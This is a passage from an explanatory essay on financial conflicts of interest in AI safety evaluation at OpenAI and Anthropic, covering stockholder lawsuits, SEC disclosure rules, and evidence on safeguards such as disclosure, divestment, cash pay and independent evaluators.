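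The judge's order also gives details of the profit caps. The charity would have received the excess only after other partners had made more than $250 billion. Microsoft's profits on its first $1 billion were capped at $20 billion, or 20 times that investment, much lower than the 100 times that Ebrahim reported. The cap on the $10 billion it invested in 2023 started at $60 billion and rose by 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to double it about every four years.

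According to the same order, Altman shared plans with Microsoft in 2022 that included removing the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". OpenAI was evidently worried about the tax rule against private benefit, but one response it considered was to weaken the charity's control rather than reduce what private parties could earn.

### Stockholders who sue for the mission

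Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty of a Delaware PBC's directors. Section 367 of the state's corporate law requires them to own at least 2 percent of the shares, alone or as a group. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

| Company | Smallest holding that allows a lawsuit | Who could qualify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, unlisted, at a valuation of $852 billion | About $17 billion | The Foundation, Microsoft, a few very large investors, or a large group of staff |
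| Anthropic, listed, at $83 a share | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares | Many funds, wealthy individuals and employees |

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit far easier to bring. However, stockholders who sued to make the company more cautious would usually be asking for a change that lowers the value of their own shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's single share carries no claim on profits, so the trust probably can't sue under section 367 unless Anthropic's charter gives it that right. The OpenAI Foundation easily qualifies to sue, but most of its directors also sit on the board they would be suing.

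Not For Private Gain found no reported case, as of May 2025, in which stockholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission, although Delaware had allowed such corporations for more than a decade. This is partly because section 365 protects disinterested balancing decisions. Delaware law also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for a poor balancing decision, so a successful plaintiff might win only a court order, perhaps long after the model in question was released.

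### What listed companies must disclose

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates what companies tell investors. A listed company must publish how many shares each director and top executive owns, and they must normally report their trades within two business days. The company must also describe transactions of more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or a close relative has a material interest. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's stock trades, requires companies to have a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest for all staff, and to disclose any waiver for a director or executive.

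These rules would require OpenAI to disclose a good deal if it went public, but they have gaps. A stake in a supplier generally doesn't count as a material interest if the company's insiders together own less than 10 percent of the supplier and have no role there other than as directors. OpenAI might not have to report its contract with the chipmaker Cerebras as an insider deal if Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo together own less than that. The SEC also doesn't require employees below the top executives to publish their holdings, so a safety evaluator's stock would stay private.

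The SEC punishes companies for hiding insiders' interests. In 2023 the ride-hailing company Lyft paid $10 million to settle charges that it had failed to disclose a director's role in a private sale of its shares shortly before it went public. The director had earned millions of dollars from arranging the sale, which Lyft had approved. The rule required Lyft to disclose the deal but did not prohibit it.

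Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, which wrote to the SEC about OpenAI's planned listing. They want the agency to pause the offering or place conditions on it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. They are concerned about the Foundation's ability to keep control after selling its stake, and about OpenAI's articles giving the Foundation authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them. They also object to proposed SEC rules that would require less disclosure from more highly valued companies.

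Their request is reasonable as far as disclosure goes, since investors should know that a charity could halt a profitable product. But if a company describes its governance accurately, the SEC generally can't reject its offering because that governance is poor. Any SEC staff comments on OpenAI's confidential draft are not yet public.

Securities law also protects investors, whose interests may conflict with the public's. If a rushed model caused a disaster and the share price fell, shareholders could sue over misleading statements about safety, but the people the model harmed would get nothing from that lawsuit.

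### Biased judgments without an improper payment

The table compares what each enforcer could do about four kinds of conflict, in a company like OpenAI unless it says otherwise.

| Situation | IRS | State attorney general | Private plaintiff | SEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Foundation director buys stock far below its value | Can tax the gain | Can sue to recover it | Needs standing, which few people have | Can act if a listed company hid the deal |
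| The company overpays a supplier that its chief executive partly owns | Can tax him if he received an excess benefit through the supplier | Can sue if the charity's directors neglected their duties | Stockholders can sue over an unfair deal | Can act if a listed company failed to make a required disclosure |
| A company director who owns stock votes to release a risky model | No payment to tax | Can enforce the mission-only duty at OpenAI, but has no such agreement with Anthropic | Large stockholders can sue, with little chance of success | Can act only if the company misled investors |
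| A safety evaluator who owns stock reads an unclear test too hopefully | No payment to tax | The mission-only duty doesn't cover staff | No realistic claim | No duty to disclose the evaluator's holding |

In the third situation, the attorneys general would have to show that the director was thinking of the share price. They could obtain emails and minutes, and someone might have written as candidly as Brockman did in his notes. But a director who sincerely believes the model is safe will leave no such record, even if the stock has influenced that belief.

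The evaluator in the last row is harder to act against. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she estimates the chance of serious misuse at 4 percent, below the company's 5 percent limit, when it is really 6 percent. She has not lied or taken money from the company beyond her ordinary pay, and she lawfully holds stock that the company gave her. A regulator who suspected bias would need a second estimate from someone without a stake in the company, and none of the four enforcers routinely collects one.

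Some laws apply to the decision itself, whatever the motive. California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. Releasing a model that exceeded the developer's own published limit could therefore be a violation. But an estimate of 4 percent would put the model under the limit, and the penalty is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

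People injured by a model could also sue for negligence, though only after the harm had happened. Their lawyers might obtain the evaluator's stock records and argue that she had a reason to be careless, but they would still have to prove that a careful company would have decided differently.

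## Which safeguards against conflicts have worked

Regulators rarely catch a biased safety judgment afterward, so most proposed remedies try to weaken the conflict beforehand. Researchers have tested disclosure in experiments and surveyed scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) after the agency banned consulting for drug companies. Nobody seems to have measured how cash pay or donation pledges affect safety judgments at an AI company.

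| Safeguard | What it removes | Main cost | What researchers measured | Use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Secrecy, but not the stake | Little money, but it can make advisers more biased | Conflicted advisers exaggerated more after disclosure | Listing rules cover directors and top executives; no published rule covers evaluators |
| Written policy and recusal | The interested person's vote | That person's knowledge | Charities with audits and outside monitors reported fewer thefts | Both have policies, but OpenAI has not published its details |
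| Ban or forced sale | The stake itself | Angry staff, resignations, tax | Fewer NIH scientists had ties to industry | Anthropic's trustees may not own its stock |
| Cash pay for evaluators | The evaluator's own stake | Extra cash, harder hiring | Nothing yet | Neither has announced it |
| Giving stock away | Some of the donor's personal gain | The donor's wealth | Nothing yet | Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent; it matches staff gifts |
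| Outside evaluators | The evaluator's stake in the company | Fees, security risks, staff time | Pollution auditors reported more honestly when the plants no longer chose or paid them | Both have begun |

### Disclosure

Disclosure is supposed to work because people who know about an adviser's interest can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another student, who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

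Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $20.16 when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and $24.16 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice by about $6, compared with $3.35 for those who didn't. But because the advice was $4 higher, their estimates were still higher, and they earned less.

Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosing a conflict may make advice more biased because advisers exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect, or because they feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. They found a similar pattern in 2011 with house prices. In a 2013 paper on the "burden of disclosure", Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because turning it down would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure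 eased if a third party disclosed the conflict or if people could decide in private.

Disclosure worked better in other experiments. Koch and Schmidt (2010) found that it did less harm when participants had experience and advisers had a reputation to protect. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many of those who would have had to disclose one chose to avoid it. Mandatory disclosure might likewise persuade some AI evaluators to sell their stock, if their company let them.

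Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers of a safety report to decide how much to discount it, which even experts find hard. In a trial published in the *BMJ* in 2019, a medical journal showed some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. Across about 1,500 manuscripts, the statements made no significant difference to the reviewers' ratings. Those reviewers had a full manuscript to check, but readers of a safety report usually can't repeat the tests, so learning that the testers own stock gives them a reason for doubt without a way to resolve it.

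### Written policies and recusal

In 2007 the Urban Institute published a survey by Francie Ostrower of more than 5,100 American nonprofits. Only about half had a written conflict-of-interest policy. About a fifth had bought or rented something from a board member in the previous two years, and the share was 41 percent among those that spent more than $10 million a year. Most said they had paid the market price or less, but the survey relied on their own reports.

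Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2017) studied whether governance was linked to actual losses, using the significant thefts and unauthorized uses of assets that charities have had to report on Form 990 since 2008. Charities were less likely to report one if they had independent audits, if lenders or government grantors monitored them, and if they kept management in-house rather than hiring an outside firm. This is a correlation, and the data leave out thefts that nobody noticed. Still, it gives some reason to think that having people examine the accounts helps. A financial audit would not catch someone interpreting an unclear safety test too favorably, however, because that doesn't show up in the accounts.

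Recusal works best when few of the people deciding have a conflict. If one of nine directors wants to sell land to the charity, the other eight can decide. Federal criminal law likewise generally requires officials to stay out of matters that affect their own finances, with an exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 in listed companies. At Anthropic's offer price, $15,000 buys 180 shares, while the average employee's options and stock units cover about 528,000. A company that applied the federal limit would have to recuse almost everyone.

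In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over federal judges' pay. Every judge who could hear the case had a stake in it, so the justices decided it themselves under an old "rule of necessity". An AI company in which everyone owns stock would likewise end up leaving decisions to people with a stake in them.

An AI organization could exclude only its largest shareholders from a decision, which would remove the strongest financial incentives. But the remaining decision-makers would mostly report to the people excluded. The federal tax rules on charities' deals do not treat a director as disinterested if the person who stands to gain is their boss. By that standard, an evaluator who owned no stock would still not count as disinterested if she reported to a founder who stood to gain.

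### Bans and forced sales

In December 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that NIH scientists had taken consulting fees from drug companies, sometimes while doing work that mattered to those companies. In February 2005 the agency's director, Elias Zerhouni, announced a ban on consulting for drug and biotechnology companies. He also ordered about 6,000 employees to sell all their stock in such companies and limited other employees to $15,000 in any one company.

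Staff protested, and the final rule that August kept the consulting ban but greatly relaxed the stock restrictions. Only about 200 senior officials, with their spouses and young children, had to sell holdings above $15,000 in a single company.

Darren Zinner, a health policy researcher, and his colleagues surveyed NIH scientists a few years later. In *Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies* (2010), they reported that the proportion with industry ties had fallen from about 52 to 33 percent, with no visible loss in research output. About 80 percent of the scientists thought the rules were too strict. In an earlier staff survey, which the *Washington Post* reported in 2006, nearly 40 percent of those doing hands-on research said they were looking for another job or considering it because of the rules. The later survey suggests that the rules did less damage than those answers had indicated,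 although it can't show what the people who left would have discovered.

The ban therefore changed behavior, which most safeguards have not been shown to do. But the survey measured only ties and publications, not whether the scientists' judgments about drugs became fairer.

A broad order for NIH employees to sell shares they had bought with their own money lasted about six months. That is a warning for AI companies, where shares make up much of staff pay and a ban without a replacement would be a large pay cut.

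Congress lets government officials defer tax on the gain when they must sell an asset to avoid a conflict. Under section 1043 of the tax code, the official must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or a diversified fund within 60 days. The tax is then not due until the replacement is sold. Someone who sold stock worth $10 million that had cost $1 million could put off up to $2.1 million in federal tax.

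Private employees get no such deferral. This matters most for early staff who exercised their options years ago at a low price and would owe tax on nearly the whole value of their shares if they sold. It matters much less for holders of restricted stock units, who owe income tax on the full value at vesting whether or not they sell, so selling at once adds almost no tax. An AI company could require its evaluators to sell each batch of stock units as it vests, as long as no lock-up prevented the sale. The evaluators would still have a stake in the share price through their unvested units.

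### Cash pay for evaluators

Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash would also deal with unvested stock. In 2024 a mid-level researcher at a large AI company earned perhaps $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 100 evaluators would have cost about $60 million a year, which Anthropic now takes in as revenue in about eight hours. Unvested stock units are worth an average of $16 million per person at the offer price, so buying out the existing awards of 100 evaluators would cost $1.6 billion, or about nine days' revenue.

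A fixed sum might still look like a bad deal to someone who expects the stock to triple. A company could partly address this by paying evaluators in shares of a broad index fund that vest over four years, which would keep the incentive to stay. The fund would hold some AI companies, but a 5 percent fall in Anthropic's price would barely affect its value.

Supporters of equity worry that evaluators without it would lose influence over colleagues who have it. No company has tried paying evaluators in cash instead of equity, so nobody knows whether engineers would take them less seriously or welcome an opinion they didn't have to discount for financial interest. Carlsmith worried that safety jobs would attract weaker candidates if the cash fell short, but the sums above suggest that a rich company could pay enough to solve this problem.

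Evaluation involves people at several levels of a company. Engineers choose which tests to run, managers interpret the results, and executives make the final decision. Paying only the testing team in cash would remove some of the smallest conflicts in the company and leave the founders' in place. It would also make it awkward to move between safety and other teams. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a fixed fee were still biased because they had taken a side.

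One variation would give staff equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. The idea is appealing, but someone would have to decide when that had happened, and the payment might come decades too late to influence anyone.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced cash-only pay for its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says independent evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating", but the company has published no similar rule for its employees, who run many of the same kinds of tests.

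### Giving the stock away

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's registration statement calls its founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their equity "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Until a founder transfers the shares, the founder still owns them and can change the amount, timing or recipient. A revocable pledge reduces a conflict of interest only to the extent that the person intends to keep it.

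Staff donations are further along. Canelakes reported that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program, and *TechCrunch* estimated their pledges at about $23 billion in stock. The company's match would add some $53 billion at $95 a share. Anthropic pays the match in non-voting Class N stock, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Other shareholders bear the cost through dilution, which is the subject of Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

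A donor can still gain from a higher share price because any shares she hasn't pledged become more valuable. Her tax deduction also grows, since donors can normally deduct the market value of listed stock they give to a public charity after holding it for more than a year, within yearly limits. At the top federal rate, a share worth $100 on the day of the gift saves her up to $35, and a share worth $50 saves up to $17.50. If she gives to a donor-advised fund, she also continues to advise on where the money goes, and a larger fund brings her more influence and invitations.

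A sincere donor also cares how much money reaches charity, which depends on the share price. *TechCrunch* estimated that staff pledges, Anthropic's match and its Public Benefit Fund total $156 billion at about $95 a share. Canelakes recalculated the total at $87.64 a share as about $144 billion, so each dollar on the share price is worth about $1.6 billion to charity. A safety delay that cut the price by 5 percent from $87.64 would cost charities more than $7 billion.

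The Public Benefit Fund has another reason to want Anthropic to grow, because the board may give it an additional 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as *TechCrunch* reported, the first grant would come at about $124.50 a share and give the fund roughly $42 billion in stock. This resembles the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, except that the threshold is much closer.

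Giving stock away reduces these incentives most if the charity sells it promptly and buys something else. The lock-up delays most staff gifts at Anthropic, and donor-advised funds don't have to pay out a minimum each year. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, went further than a pledge and, according to a spokesperson, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The public doesn't know which nonprofit it is or whether it has sold any shares.

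### How recipients acquire the conflict

When a donor gives away Anthropic stock, or money that depends on it, the recipient gets an interest in the company too. Moskovitz and Tuna founded Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion to causes that include AI safety. Suppose a small AI safety group, whose staff own no Anthropic stock, expects $4 million of its $10 million yearly budget from Anthropic employees. If the group publishes research that leads to a long pause in AI development, its donors will have less to give and some may be annoyed, which could put the staff's jobs at risk.

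The social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the links among AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI systems. He said he was describing a structure, not accusing individuals. He argued that the public would not call an environmental watchdog independent if it received money from oil company investors through a charity. The comparison is fair as a point about appearances, but it is weaker evidence about whether the money has changed anyone's findings.

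Some people in this network have been very critical of Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman discussed, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". The prospect of enormous donations has evidently not silenced him, but as with employees, nobody can count the groups that decided to say nothing.

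The evaluation nonprofit METR has adopted one of the clearest rules in the field. It takes no money from frontier AI companies and refuses donations that their employees make or direct. The rule doesn't cover early investors who never worked at a company. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Excluding such investors too would lose evaluators a lot of funding, because many of the people willing to pay for AI safety work became interested in AI early enough to invest in it.

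### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can avoid the most direct conflict because a company doesn't have to pay them in its stock. They can also resign or publish criticism without forfeiting unvested shares. *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes a commenter who called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest".

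In autumn 2026, Anthropic signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It also began giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on equipment it supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors in November.

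Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is funding the work directly and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is evaluating a company that is both its client and its supplier.

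If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue. Accenture could afford to lose the contract, but the loss would be much harder for Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations. Small assessors are even more exposed to losing a client, and some may hold equity in the companies they assess or receive bonuses tied to those companies' results, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

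The best evidence on how to pay outside inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecked some of their readings and later added a bonus for accuracy. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

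The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the pool, the random assignment or the rechecks accounted for most of the effect. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its users. But the study measured a change in behavior by both the inspectors and the people they inspected, and no other safeguard here has comparable evidence.

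American nuclear plants use a similar arrangement, and Bak-Coleman noted that the idea of embedded AI evaluators borrows from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs the inspectors who work at each plant, limits them to seven years there and forbids its staff to own stock in the companies it regulates. The industry pays most of the cost through fees, but a plant can't choose its inspector or stop paying one it dislikes.

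**Access.** METR doesn't take AI companies' money, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them and can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. An evaluator who expects to need that permission again has a reason to avoid offending the developer. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can also require METR to remove certain sensitive findings before publication. Some such power is hard to avoid, since a report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons could itself be dangerous. SecureBio, another evaluator, limits redactions more strictly. It withholds dangerous or proprietary details, but developers may not redact its results to hide a poor performance, and it indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

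Evaluators may also hope to work for the company they are judging. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mainly criticizes AEF-1, the Forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they have just left such a job or are about to take one. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic before the listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the standard required, though METR kept the evaluator on the work.

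An evaluator in that position may have more at stake than a current employee. An evaluator who writes a harsh report could lose a job offer that might include several million dollars in stock, whereas an employee who gives an unwelcome opinion usually keeps her job. Medical and scientific journals deal with this by asking authors about competing interests from the past several years. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

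AEF-1 is also lenient about assessors' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. American cardiology associations are stricter with the panels that write their guidelines. An expert with ties to a maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

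A 48-month rule would exclude many qualified AI evaluators, though, because the field is only a few years old and many of the people who know how to test an advanced model learned to do it at an AI company. Cooper and Golec found that excluding members with conflicts reduced the expertise on the FDA's drug committees. METR's conflict policy uses a more flexible test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's conflict would trust the assessment materially less. This could allow a former OpenAI researcher with no remaining stock to take part, but METR's own staff have to judge what the outsider would think.
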